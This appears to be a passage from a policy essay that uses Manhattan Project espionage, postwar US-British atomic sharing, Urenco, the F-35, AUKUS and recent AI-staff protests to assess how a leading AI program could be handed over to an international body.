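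By 1950 British security knew that Bruno Pontecorvo had communist relatives, and he had agreed to leave secret work for a job at Liverpool University. Before he could start, he disappeared with his wife and three children. They travelled through Sweden and Finland to the Soviet Union in September.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked Pontecorvo as the second most damaging of four "betrayers", behind Fuchs and ahead of Nunn May. It conceded that he might not have passed on anything before he fled, but reasoned that the Soviet Union now had an excellent physicist and access to everything he remembered. Pontecorvo never admitted to spying. He probably left for political reasons, though he may also have feared what investigators would do after Fuchs's arrest. If he did spy from 1943, he went undetected for seven years.

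His departure illustrates a risk to a joint AI body that is separate from espionage. A researcher could work honestly for years and then move to a rival, still remembering the training methods well. Moving someone out of secret work doesn't remove what they know, and a democracy can't easily stop a person who has committed no crime from travelling.

### Spies among the Americans

David Greenglass, an American soldier, worked as a machinist at Los Alamos from the summer of 1944. He had joined the Young Communist League in 1938. His wife recruited him at the urging of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He gave Gold sketches of parts he was working on and lists of people at the laboratory. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that he could get information far beyond what his job required. Fuchs's exposure led investigators to Gold, who led them to Greenglass.

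Theodore Hall was the youngest physicist on the project. A Soviet cable of November 12, 1944, gave his full name and reported that he had handed over an account of Los Alamos, its leading people and their work. A memorandum by the US Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) noted that the authorities couldn't arrest him because they had no evidence apart from the cables. Fuchs could have been in the same position if he had kept quiet. The public learned about Hall only when the government released the cables in the mid-1990s, as Pruitt recounts. Hall then admitted what he had done, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

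In 2019 historians identified another American spy at Los Alamos, a soldier named Oscar Seborer.

| | Background | Known spying began | Authorities identified the person | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | British-born | 1942 | September 1945 | About 3 years |
| Fuchs | German-born, British from 1942 | August 1941 | Late summer 1949 | 8 years |
| Pontecorvo | Italian-born, British from 1948 | Unproven | Fled in September 1950 | Unknown |
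| Greenglass | American-born | Winter of 1944–45 | June 1950 | More than 5 years |
| Hall | American-born | Autumn 1944 | By August 1950 | Less than 6 years; never charged |

Routine vetting and monitoring caught none of these spies while they were active. An AI program can't count on a defector or readable enemy cables, and eight years would be far too long to wait. It would have to rely more on making it hard for its own staff to steal, for example by limiting how much data can leave a building.

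### Were foreigners the greater risk?

One of the 19 British Mission scientists on Fakley's list for Los Alamos, or 5.3 percent, is a known spy. Including the roughly 35 British staff at Berkeley, none of whom is a proven spy, lowers the rate to about 1.9 percent. Los Alamos had three known American spies, or 0.12 percent of its American staff if they numbered 2,500, a round figure for 1945.

The British figure depends entirely on Fuchs. It would have been zero if Chadwick had succeeded in keeping him away from Los Alamos, so these figures are weaker evidence against the foreigners than they may seem.

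One of the four known Los Alamos spies, Fuchs, was among the 19 Britons there, but this is weak evidence that being foreign mattered. If the four had been scattered at random among all 2,519 people, the chance of finding at least one among the Britons would have been only about 3 percent. But the American total includes clerks, machinists and guards, while the British group consisted of scientists, whom Soviet intelligence had more reason to want. If we assume there were 500 American scientists and count only the two physicists known to have spied, Fuchs and Hall, the chance rises to about 7 percent. If two more American physicists spied undetected, it is about 14 percent.

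Other spies may well have gone undiscovered. Hall's name stayed out of the news for about 50 years and Seborer's for more than 70. Clarence Hiskey, an American chemist on the project whom investigators suspected of spying, was never charged. The British cases may also be better known simply because two of the spies confessed.

The rates also depend on who counts as foreign. Nunn May was a foreigner to the Americans but not to the British officials who vetted him. Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, both on the American staff, were immigrants from Europe. If everyone born outside the United States counts as foreign, the foreign group includes them and many of their colleagues, and its rate falls.

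Communist sympathies were probably a better warning than nationality, since Nunn May, Fuchs and Greenglass had all belonged to communist organisations. But the physicist J. D. Bernal was an open communist who did secret work for Britain throughout the war, including planning for the Normandy landings, and MI5 detected no leak from him. A strict rule against communists would also have excluded him. There are too few cases to tell how much risk foreign staff add, but a ban on them at Los Alamos would still have left Hall, Greenglass and Seborer inside.

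### How much time did the spies save?

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass together had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It reasoned that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. That is a rather weak basis, because the two countries may have been held back by different shortages. The committee didn't mention Hall, and it included Pontecorvo, who may have contributed nothing.

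The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested one in August 1949, so by his estimate the intelligence saved roughly two or three years. The Independent's obituary of Nunn May notes that scholars still struggle to establish what each spy contributed.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet program differ partly because people disagree about what was holding the program back. A bomb design saves little time if the country is still searching for uranium and building reactors, but it saves a lot if the material is ready and the scientists don't know how to make a bomb from it. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a rival lacks chips or methods.

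Knowing which methods to avoid may have been as valuable to Soviet scientists as knowing which ones worked. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and Fuchs knew about the one that turned out to be far better than the others. Weisskopf told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of work to ignore. An AI program's records of failed experiments may therefore need as much protection as its successful recipes, even though they look less important.

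Accounts also differ on how much a spy can usefully convey. Nunn May claimed that even an expert physicist would need six months in a laboratory to learn anything useful about atomic research, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Weisskopf thought Fuchs could have put vital information about the bomb into a number of pages, if skilled scientists read them. By August 1945 the American government had itself published some of the basic science in an official account of the project.

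The spies' reports also overlapped. Hall and Greenglass were sending information from Los Alamos while Fuchs was there, so without him the Soviets would still have received some information, but with less detail and without his reports to check the others against. The damage from admitting the British Mission was therefore smaller than the total damage from Soviet spying, perhaps much smaller. Using Fuchs as an argument against foreign staff requires an estimate of how much he added to what the American spies sent, and none of these estimates of the time saved measures that.

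## Secret programs shared with allies after 1946

The United States stopped sharing most atomic secrets with Britain in August 1946, three years before anyone identified Fuchs as a spy, and took twelve years to resume full cooperation. Since then, allies have shared secret or tightly controlled technology through a uranium enrichment company, a fighter aircraft program and a submarine pact. These cases offer some evidence about which partners a government will accept, what it will still withhold from them, how secrets leak and how long the paperwork takes.

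### Britain and the United States, 1946–1958

#### Promises that Congress hadn't seen

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, that atomic collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement. After he died, American officials couldn't find their copy.

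President Truman signed a further promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada in November 1945. Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, thought this covered help with building reactors to make plutonium, since Britain had given up its own wartime program to help the Americans. Truman answered that he had meant basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, adds that the UN Charter might have required the three countries to register a new agreement publicly. American officials feared this would damage the UN talks on international control. The negotiations stopped in the spring of 1946.

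Meanwhile, Congress was writing the law that became known as the McMahon Act. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the public learned about the Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress made the bill much stricter. It changed the title of the section on information from "Dissemination" to "Control". The final Act made no exception for Britain or Canada, and it allowed the death penalty for passing on Restricted Data.

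McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. Congress's reaction when it did find out makes this doubtful. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes how Acheson told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the agreement on May 12, 1947. Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg were outraged that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs. They wanted to get out of the agreement and to make Britain give up uranium in return for economic aid. If Congress had learned of the agreement a year earlier, it might have had the same argument sooner.

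A president could make similar promises about an AI program without telling Congress, especially if the program was secret. The commitments Britain received depended on Roosevelt staying alive, so allies would be wise to insist on a congressional vote before they gave anything up.

#### The exchange of 1948

Britain regained access to some information because it had uranium the Americans needed. Under a 1946 arrangement, it received half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and it was accumulating more than it could use. According to Hewlett and Duncan, American plants didn't have enough to run at full capacity.

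The McMahon Act still restricted sharing secret information with Britain. Lawyers at the Atomic Energy Commission argued that the Act allowed exchanges that made the United States safer, because it told the commission to control such information so as to "assure the common defense and security". The same clause had been used to cut Britain off, but this reading justified a partial exchange without a vote to amend the law. A small group of officials could probably interpret today's secrecy laws in a similar way, but another group could reverse that interpretation just as easily.

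In January 1948, the three governments recorded the result as the minutes of a committee meeting, which avoided the need for a Senate vote. They called it a "modus vivendi", a temporary working arrangement. The United States would receive all the uranium produced in the Congo for two years and much of the British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Britain gave up its veto over use of the bomb. In return, the countries would exchange information in nine areas, which included health and safety, the basic properties of reactor materials and the design of some power reactors, but not weapons.

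Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. He was trying to win over sceptical senators, so he had reason to exaggerate. But according to Arneson, the 1946 Act then kept the United States from sharing as much as Britain wanted.

The uranium is the most useful part of this history for an AI agreement. Allies that control something the lead state needs every year, such as chipmaking equipment, can reopen a negotiation they have lost. But Britain used up much of its bargaining power in one deal, giving up most of its spare uranium in return for a promise of cooperation that American officials could interpret narrowly.

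#### Fuchs, Maclean and positive vetting

After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. American officials had already been discussing a deal in which Britain would limit its own program and receive American bombs. Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended those talks. Acheson later wrote that they did not resume during his time as Secretary of State.

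Historians disagree about how much else the Fuchs case destroyed. Brown writes that Fuchs's confession ended the modus vivendi. But Arneson, apparently writing for a summit in December 1953, described the arrangement as still in force, with information still moving in the nine areas. *What's the Context?*, by Foreign Office historians, also argues that the basic relationship survived, partly because there had been American spies too. The case seems to have stopped the sharing from expanding without ending what already existed.

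A second case, that of Donald Maclean, was in some ways more embarrassing. Maclean, who defected to the Soviet Union in 1951, had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. He sat on the committee that supervised the partnership and told it that Britain would build atomic weapons. He was born in London to a British cabinet minister, so a rule against foreign scientists would not have stopped him. A joint AI body would face security risks from its governors as well as its researchers. Member states would choose the governors and would probably object to another government investigating them.

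Britain needed to show the Americans that its vetting had improved. Before 1951 it had mostly relied on what officials called negative vetting, which meant checking MI5's records and clearing a person if nothing bad turned up. Positive vetting, which Britain began using that year, required investigators to make active inquiries through questionnaires, references and interviews as well as records. Lomas, in *Security, scandal and the Security Commission Report, 1981*, writes that the government first expected to vet about 1,000 civil servants this way. It raised the number to 11,000, partly in response to American demands after a three-country conference on atomic security in July 1951.

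The positive vetting system kept growing and covered 68,000 posts by the early 1980s, with new reviews every five years. One check cost £700 in 1980. The system also missed people, including Geoffrey Prime, who passed his vetting and spied for the Soviet Union from inside GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Better vetting didn't quickly restore American trust. In the early 1950s, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Britain now did full background investigations on new applicants and had agreed to do them on everyone already in the program. He still thought exchanges would be very difficult "in the present atmosphere". He also worried that the United States was losing the Canadians' goodwill, even though the best-known spy was British. His remarks are recorded in minutes of the commission's advisory committee, published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

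The United States gave Britain some secrets only on condition that it didn't pass them even to the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth. Lomas, in *Crocodiles in the corridors*, found British officials citing this condition in the late 1940s as a reason to keep people from India and Pakistan out of secret work. In the mid-1950s GCHQ asked to turn away "coloured" applicants, and its wording would have excluded people born in Britain. Recent arrivals were hard to vet because British records revealed little about them, but that can't explain a bar on people who had lived in Britain all their lives. A lead state that makes secrecy a condition of sharing should ask how its partners apply the condition, because they may use it as cover for their own prejudices.

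#### What had changed by 1958

Congress relaxed the Act slightly in 1954, and a 1955 agreement let the United States share some military information with Britain. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration offered Britain submarine reactor technology, then withdrew the offer after a dispute with the Joint Committee over whether the law allowed it and whether British security was good enough. That autumn the Suez crisis, in which the United States opposed a British and French attack on Egypt, brought relations to their lowest point since the war.

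Less than two years later, the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange nuclear weapon designs. Several things had changed. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans suddenly feared they were behind. The United States wanted to base missiles in Britain. Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister, was a wartime friend of Eisenhower's and wrote to him within days of Sputnik to suggest pooling their efforts. In November, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb.

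Britain's own bomb mattered most legally, because Congress had amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing such weapons. Britain was the only country that qualified. The agreement between the two countries, as printed by the United Nations, repeats the phrase and adds that the exchange can take place without risk to either country's security. Eisenhower noted Britain's progress and its contribution to mutual defence when he approved the agreement.

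Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets after it had shown it could manage without many of them. When weapon designers from both sides met in August and September 1958, the Americans described nine of their designs and the British described seven. One British scientist estimated that his side gained two years of knowledge. Fakley writes that the two countries' separate work over the previous eleven years had been remarkably similar, so Britain had rediscovered, at its own expense, much of what the McMahon Act had withheld.

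The 1958 test would be a bad rule for admitting members to a joint AI body. Few if any of the allies in Forethought's plan would pass, and those that wanted to qualify would first have to build a rival program, which a joint body is supposed to make unnecessary. A lead state might still find the test attractive, because an ally with its own leading model would learn less from seeing another. The test is reasonable for deciding who may see a particular training method.

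### Urenco

Urenco is probably the best example of several governments running a secret technology together as equals. It enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin very fast. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each worked on centrifuges separately in the 1960s and had classified the results. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which took effect in July 1971.

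Under the treaty, a company runs the plants and sells the fuel, while a joint committee of the three governments oversees the use of the technology. The committee can act only if all three agree, and an outsider can get the technology only if all three consent. The governments follow common rules on what to classify and how to protect it. Each clears its own people and the others accept the result, with no lead state.

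This arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years. But the partners had an advantage that an AI handover wouldn't have. None of them was far ahead and each brought its own research, so they all had something to lose from a leak and something to gain from the others' work.

#### How Khan got in

The secrets leaked within five years. In May 1972, A. Q. Khan, whose network later sold weapon designs to Libya, took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Dutch officials gave him a low-level clearance after hearing that he had lived in Europe for about a decade and planned to become a Dutch citizen. He was soon visiting the plant at Almelo, where he could see much that his clearance didn't cover.

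Khan also spoke German and Dutch, and in late 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge for Urenco. He had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister that September, a few months after India tested a nuclear device. Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared his office, grew suspicious and warned their superiors, who did little. Veerman later lost his job. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975, and in December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts.

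Pakistan used this information to build its own enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he hadn't properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in the 1970s because it wanted to watch him. If Lubbers was right, the CIA's request helped the leak continue.

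Urenco's joint rules were fairly strict on paper, but they failed because FDO, a small Dutch subcontractor, didn't follow them. The designs that Khan translated were German, so West Germany lost secrets through a firm it didn't employ and a clearance it hadn't issued. For an AI program, the equivalent of FDO might be a company that labels data or repairs cooling systems. The founders would need the right to inspect one another's subcontractors.

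Excluding Pakistanis from Urenco's work would have prevented Khan's leak but not the next one. Around 1989 Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German who had worked for one of Urenco's German contractors, helped sell centrifuge designs to Iraq. A German court convicted him of treason ten years later.

#### Machines that the host can't open

When Urenco planned the plant that opened in New Mexico in 2010, the three governments didn't want to give away the centrifuge technology, even to their most powerful ally. They made an agreement with Washington in 1992, and another in 2011 that included France, whose nuclear industry had by then bought half of the company that makes the centrifuges. Under what officials call a "black box" arrangement, that company builds and installs the machines. The plant's staff run them and sell the enriched uranium but don't learn how to design or make a centrifuge. American regulators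 get the information they need to license the plant.

In this case, the United States accepted a secret machine on its own soil and promised not to open it. The founders of a joint AI body would ask nearly the same of it. The United States agreed because it gained a domestic supply of reactor fuel without having to develop the technology. A lead state that had built the AI model itself would gain much less from such a promise.

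The black box also relies on centrifuges being hard to make. If American officials broke the agreement and took one apart, they would still need to learn to manufacture thousands of them, which would take years and be hard to hide from the owners. Someone who extracted model weights from a sealed machine could start using them the same day. For an AI program, the arrangement would be better suited to lending out a model's services.

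### The F-35

Belfield takes the F-35, an American-led fighter, as a model for sharing AI. Eight countries joined its development: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey. Britain joined first, in January 2001, and paid about $2 billion, more than any other partner. British companies make roughly 15 percent of each aircraft by value.

The partners helped pay for and build the aircraft, but this didn't entitle them to the source code, the human-readable version of its software. An air force with the source code could add its own weapons or change how the sensors work without asking the Americans. The United States refused to share it because it would also reveal some of the aircraft's most sensitive abilities. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft without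 the technology needed to operate them independently.

President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced a compromise that May, and their governments signed an agreement in December. It promised Britain "operational sovereignty", the ability to use, maintain and upgrade its aircraft on its own authority. Britain got this promise almost six years after joining the program, and the promise didn't include the code. In 2009 the official in charge of the program's international affairs confirmed that no partner would receive the code.

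The partners got control over some of the data that the code uses. An F-35 carries files that help it recognise enemy radars and missiles, and an air force needs to change these files for each region. Australia, Britain and Canada set up a joint laboratory to prepare them, and Norway and Italy set up another, both at an American air base in Florida. Israel, which bought the aircraft without being a development partner, negotiated permission to add some of its own electronics and weapons.

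This arrangement can work for a partner that trusts the United States. An AI equivalent would let members adapt a model to their own languages, laws and armed forces without seeing the weights or the training code. They could usually use the model as they liked, but they couldn't check it for hidden behaviour and would depend on the lead state for every new version.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defence system, out of a serious concern that the system would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkish companies were making more than 900 parts for the F-35, and Turkey had paid for aircraft that it never received. The United States found other suppliers, at some cost and delay. Turkey's role in the supply chain gave it less protection than it might have expected.

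#### The worry in 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, while talking about acquiring Greenland from Denmark and making Canada a state. Rumours spread that the F-35 contained a "kill switch" the Americans could use to ground an ally's aircraft. The Pentagon and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, denied it. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, and Portugal's defence minister suggested that his country might choose a different aircraft.

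No evidence of a kill switch in the F-35 has emerged, and the United States would hardly need one. Without American spare parts and software updates, an allied fleet would gradually become harder to fly and easier to shoot down. A hosted AI model could stop working at once, as Anthropic's customers abroad discovered in June 2026. The partners paid for the F-35 when few of them expected a quarrel with Washington, and by 2025 most were too committed to change their plans cheaply. Members of a joint AI body should assume that their relations will at some point be worse than when they sign.

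Hackers took large amounts of F-35 data from contractors. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping Chinese hackers steal American military aircraft data, including material on the F-35. The same year, intruders took about 30 gigabytes of data, including F-35 material, from an Australian engineering firm with some 50 employees. The Australian data was export-controlled but not classified. The thefts were from companies in both the lead state and an ally, and Khan also gained access through a company.

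### AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact on September 15, 2021. Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines under the first part of the pact, and the three countries will jointly develop other military technology, including AI, under the second. All three belong to the Five Eyes, so this is about the easiest group of countries for the United States to share secrets with.

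The AUKUS governments arranged one kind of sharing quickly. The Atomic Energy Act already let the United States give an ally information about submarine reactors under a special agreement. They signed one in November 2021, and it took effect on February 8, 2022, 146 days after AUKUS was announced. Australia still won't get everything. Its submarines will have sealed reactors that need no refueling during their working lives, so Australia won't have to handle or make the fuel.

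Ordinary defence trade took much longer. Companies in the three countries still needed American licences to exchange most military technology, and the State Department could not exempt them until Congress changed the law in December 2023. Congress made the exemption conditional on Australia and Britain having export controls comparable to the American ones. In April 2024 the administration told Congress that the two countries did not yet meet this condition. Australia passed a law that makes it a crime to supply certain technology to some foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The exemption took effect on September 1, 2024, after 1,082 days.

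It still requires companies and agencies to enrol as authorised users, and technologies on an excluded list still need licences. The United States had already signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007 for much the same purpose. Those treaties took about five years to come into force, and companies made little use of them because the conditions were awkward.

No leak from the AUKUS exemptions has become public, but the exemptions are recent and a successful theft might stay secret for years. In the best-known attempt to sell submarine secrets in this period, Jonathan Toebbe, an American engineer for the US Navy, began offering reactor designs to a foreign government in 2020. The FBI arrested him in October 2021, before Australia had access to any such designs.

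The reactor agreement took 146 days, against 1,082 in the other case, because a law written long before had already settled who could approve it and how Congress would review it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI well before anyone agreed to a handover. It could name the kinds of findings the president may share, the security a recipient must have and a short period for Congress to object. Without such a law, even Australia and Britain might wait about three years, and Germany, Japan and South Korea would probably wait longer.

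| Case | Who was admitted | What the owners held back | What leaked | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–British atomic work after 1946 | Britain and Canada for nine topics in 1948; Britain alone for weapon designs in 1958 | Weapons and most plutonium production until 1958 | Fuchs's and Maclean's spying, most of it before the 1948 exchange | 12 years from the McMahon Act to the 1958 agreement |
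| Urenco | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany as equals; later the US as a host | Nothing in principle among the three; centrifuge design and manufacture from the US | Centrifuge designs, to Pakistan through a Dutch subcontractor and to Iraq through a German insider | 16 months from signing the treaty to its taking effect |
| F-35 | Eight paying partners, one later expelled | Full source code | Technical data, through hacked contractors in several countries | Almost 6 years from Britain's joining to its agreement on independent use |
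| AUKUS | Australia and Britain | Technologies on an excluded list; the making of reactor fuel | Nothing publicly known | 146 days for reactor information; 1,082 days for the main export exemption |

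## Would the existing staff stay and cooperate?

Congress can authorise the sharing of secrets years in advance, as it did with submarine reactors, but it can't make an engineer explain a training run properly. The joint body would depend on people who joined a different organisation, and they could let it down in four ways:

- They leave, and take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down.
- They stay but obstruct, for example by answering questions slowly or leaving failed experiments out of their reports.
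- They do their jobs but remain loyal to the lead state, and pass it the joint body's plans or keep a copy of the weights for it.
- They leak to outsiders because they think one state, or one alliance, shouldn't hold the technology.

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that international control would help with recruitment and security, but this argument applies to a new project. In a handover, the staff have already agreed to work for one government, and people who objected to that probably never joined.

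The lead state will also have picked its staff partly for their loyalty. Someone who gave up foreign travel and a better salary to keep their country ahead might well see the handover as a betrayal. Nobody has tried a handover with staff like that, so the evidence is indirect.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the American government about what should happen after the war. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, partly because scientists who knew the work would scatter to universities and continue related research. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb just over four years later. The scientists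 wanted international control, perhaps beginning with rationing uranium ore.

They made this case in a secret document, and military censors inked out parts of it. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) write that the physicists' wartime efforts to change nuclear policy all failed. Most of the dissenters still kept working and kept the secret. But Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Theodore Hall, who feared an American monopoly, became a spy.

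The scientists campaigned openly after the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project. In November 1945, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT called for international control, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945). Veterans of the atomic project founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists that month for the same purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* puts the federation's membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948. An encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, estimates that roughly 90 percent of the project's scientists supported the federation's mission.

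Even if 90 percent is too high, this is good evidence that people can build a weapon in secret for one state and then want several states to control it. But not all of them were comparable to the lead state's staff. The Franck Report explains that scientists had pushed for the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, and Germany had surrendered by the time the report was written. Researchers who joined an AI program to stay ahead of China might not want international control if China were still racing.

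The campaign also counts against MacAskill's hope that such people would accept strict security. In October 1945 President Truman backed a bill with penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had tolerated military control during the war but objected to the bill because they wanted to exchange scientific information freely in peacetime. Their opposition slowed the bill, and they then helped pass the McMahon Act, which gave them civilian control and cut Britain off. So staff who sincerely favour international control can still end up supporting a law that prevents it.

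#### The exodus from Los Alamos

Los Alamos lost about two-thirds of its staff within months of the war's end. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* puts the staff at 3,000 at its wartime peak and close to 1,000 by October 1945. Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi returned to universities, and nuclear weapons work languished until the summer of 1946, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*.

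Some people left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience, but many had more ordinary reasons. Universities were offering large salaries. Nobody knew whether the laboratory would survive, because neither the government nor the University of California, which ran it, had a plan. Families were tired of living under Army administration, and in February 1946 the town's water pipes froze for weeks. In May the new director, Norris Bradbury, announced that from September the laboratory would stop paying for departing staff to travel home. The undecided quickly made up their minds, and the staff stabilised. The laboratory did not have 3,000 employees again until 1954, according to Los Alamos Science (1983).

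A joint body could avoid much of this by offering everyone a contract before the leaders announced the handover. When Los Alamos changed managers in 2006, people feared a brain drain, but about 95 percent of employees responded to the new managers' job offers (Physics Today, *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab*, 2006). But they were keeping the same laboratory, work and government. The case gives some support to Forethought's idea of hiring an existing company, provided that staff mind a change of manager more than a change of owner.

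The date of a handover may matter as much as the contracts. In the autumn of 1945, many scientists at Los Alamos still wanted international control or an end to weapons work. By late 1946, most of those who remained shared Bradbury's belief that the country needed a weapons laboratory. A lead state that keeps its AI program secret for years will probably lose its doubters in the same way, and the joint body would then be left with the staff least likely to want international control.

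### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which in 1994 began funding civilian research by those scientists. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. By 2001 the United States had provided $227 million for the two centres, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an audit for Congress.

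The money went a long way because a mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100 a month, according to an estimate the US National Academies reported. It is harder to tell whether the grants worked, because nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their knowledge without them.

The auditors found that the State Department didn't know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked, and couldn't reach some of them. The US Energy Department ran a separate program with the same aim, and in 2007 GAO recommended that it assess whether the program was still needed. The department had about $30 million unspent that September, partly because reviewing and approving payments took so long. A joint body should get the names of the people it most needs to keep before it agrees to a retention budget.

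Most of the scientists the Moscow centre funded remained at institutes that did weapons work, and the National Academies thought they might still be spending some of their time on weapons. The centre could tolerate this because its main aim was to keep them away from other buyers. The same outcome would be a failure for a joint body, because its staff could take its money while continuing a secret program for the lead state.

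The grants would also be a much weaker incentive in AI, where a leading researcher can earn millions of dollars a year. The arrangement lasted only as long as the scientists' own government wanted it. Russia withdrew from the centre in 2015, and the centre then moved to Kazakhstan.

### Staff action at AI companies

#### Five days at OpenAI

AI researchers have shown that they can undo a change of control. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board was replaced.

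The governors of a joint body could end up in the same position as OpenAI's board. If the lead state regretted the handover, one of its own agencies could offer the whole staff jobs, leaving the governors with a model that few of their remaining employees understood. Many OpenAI employees were also about to sell shares at a high price that the crisis threatened. That makes their revolt weaker evidence of personal loyalty to Altman, but it suggests that a joint body could buy some loyalty by paying bonuses that staff would lose if the project fell apart.

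#### The military disputes of 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models without exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Nolan (2026) reported that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had urged their companies to refuse the same uses. More than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court. OpenAI's head of hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over her company's deal with the Pentagon.

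Google's staff protested hardest. In April, hundreds of its AI researchers signed a letter against classified military work, warning that AI systems "can centralize power" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google signed its contract anyway. In London, 98 percent of the union members who voted at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, backed a bid for union recognition (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). The campaigners planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving core products, and wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

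Several people left Google. A director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and in July the researcher Alex Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London, obstructed the work before she left. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also spoke to the press despite a contract that in principle forbids her from ever criticising Google, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of a BBC report.

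These protests give MacAskill some support, because many of the people a national program would want to hire dislike one government using AI as it pleases. But the protesters objected to military and surveillance uses, which several governments could approve as easily as one. Liguori would presumably leave a joint body too if its members used the model for targeting.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They didn't ask anyone to give up a model, so their signatures don't show support for a handover. But the statement does suggest that a joint body could find senior people willing to work for it if it recruited from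 the companies as well as from the secret program.

Staff may have less power to resist than they did in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former employees think layoffs and automation have weakened them. One who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. People in a classified program would find organising harder still, because need-to-know rules limit whom they can talk to. This makes an open revolt against a handover less likely, but staff could still easily obstruct it quietly.

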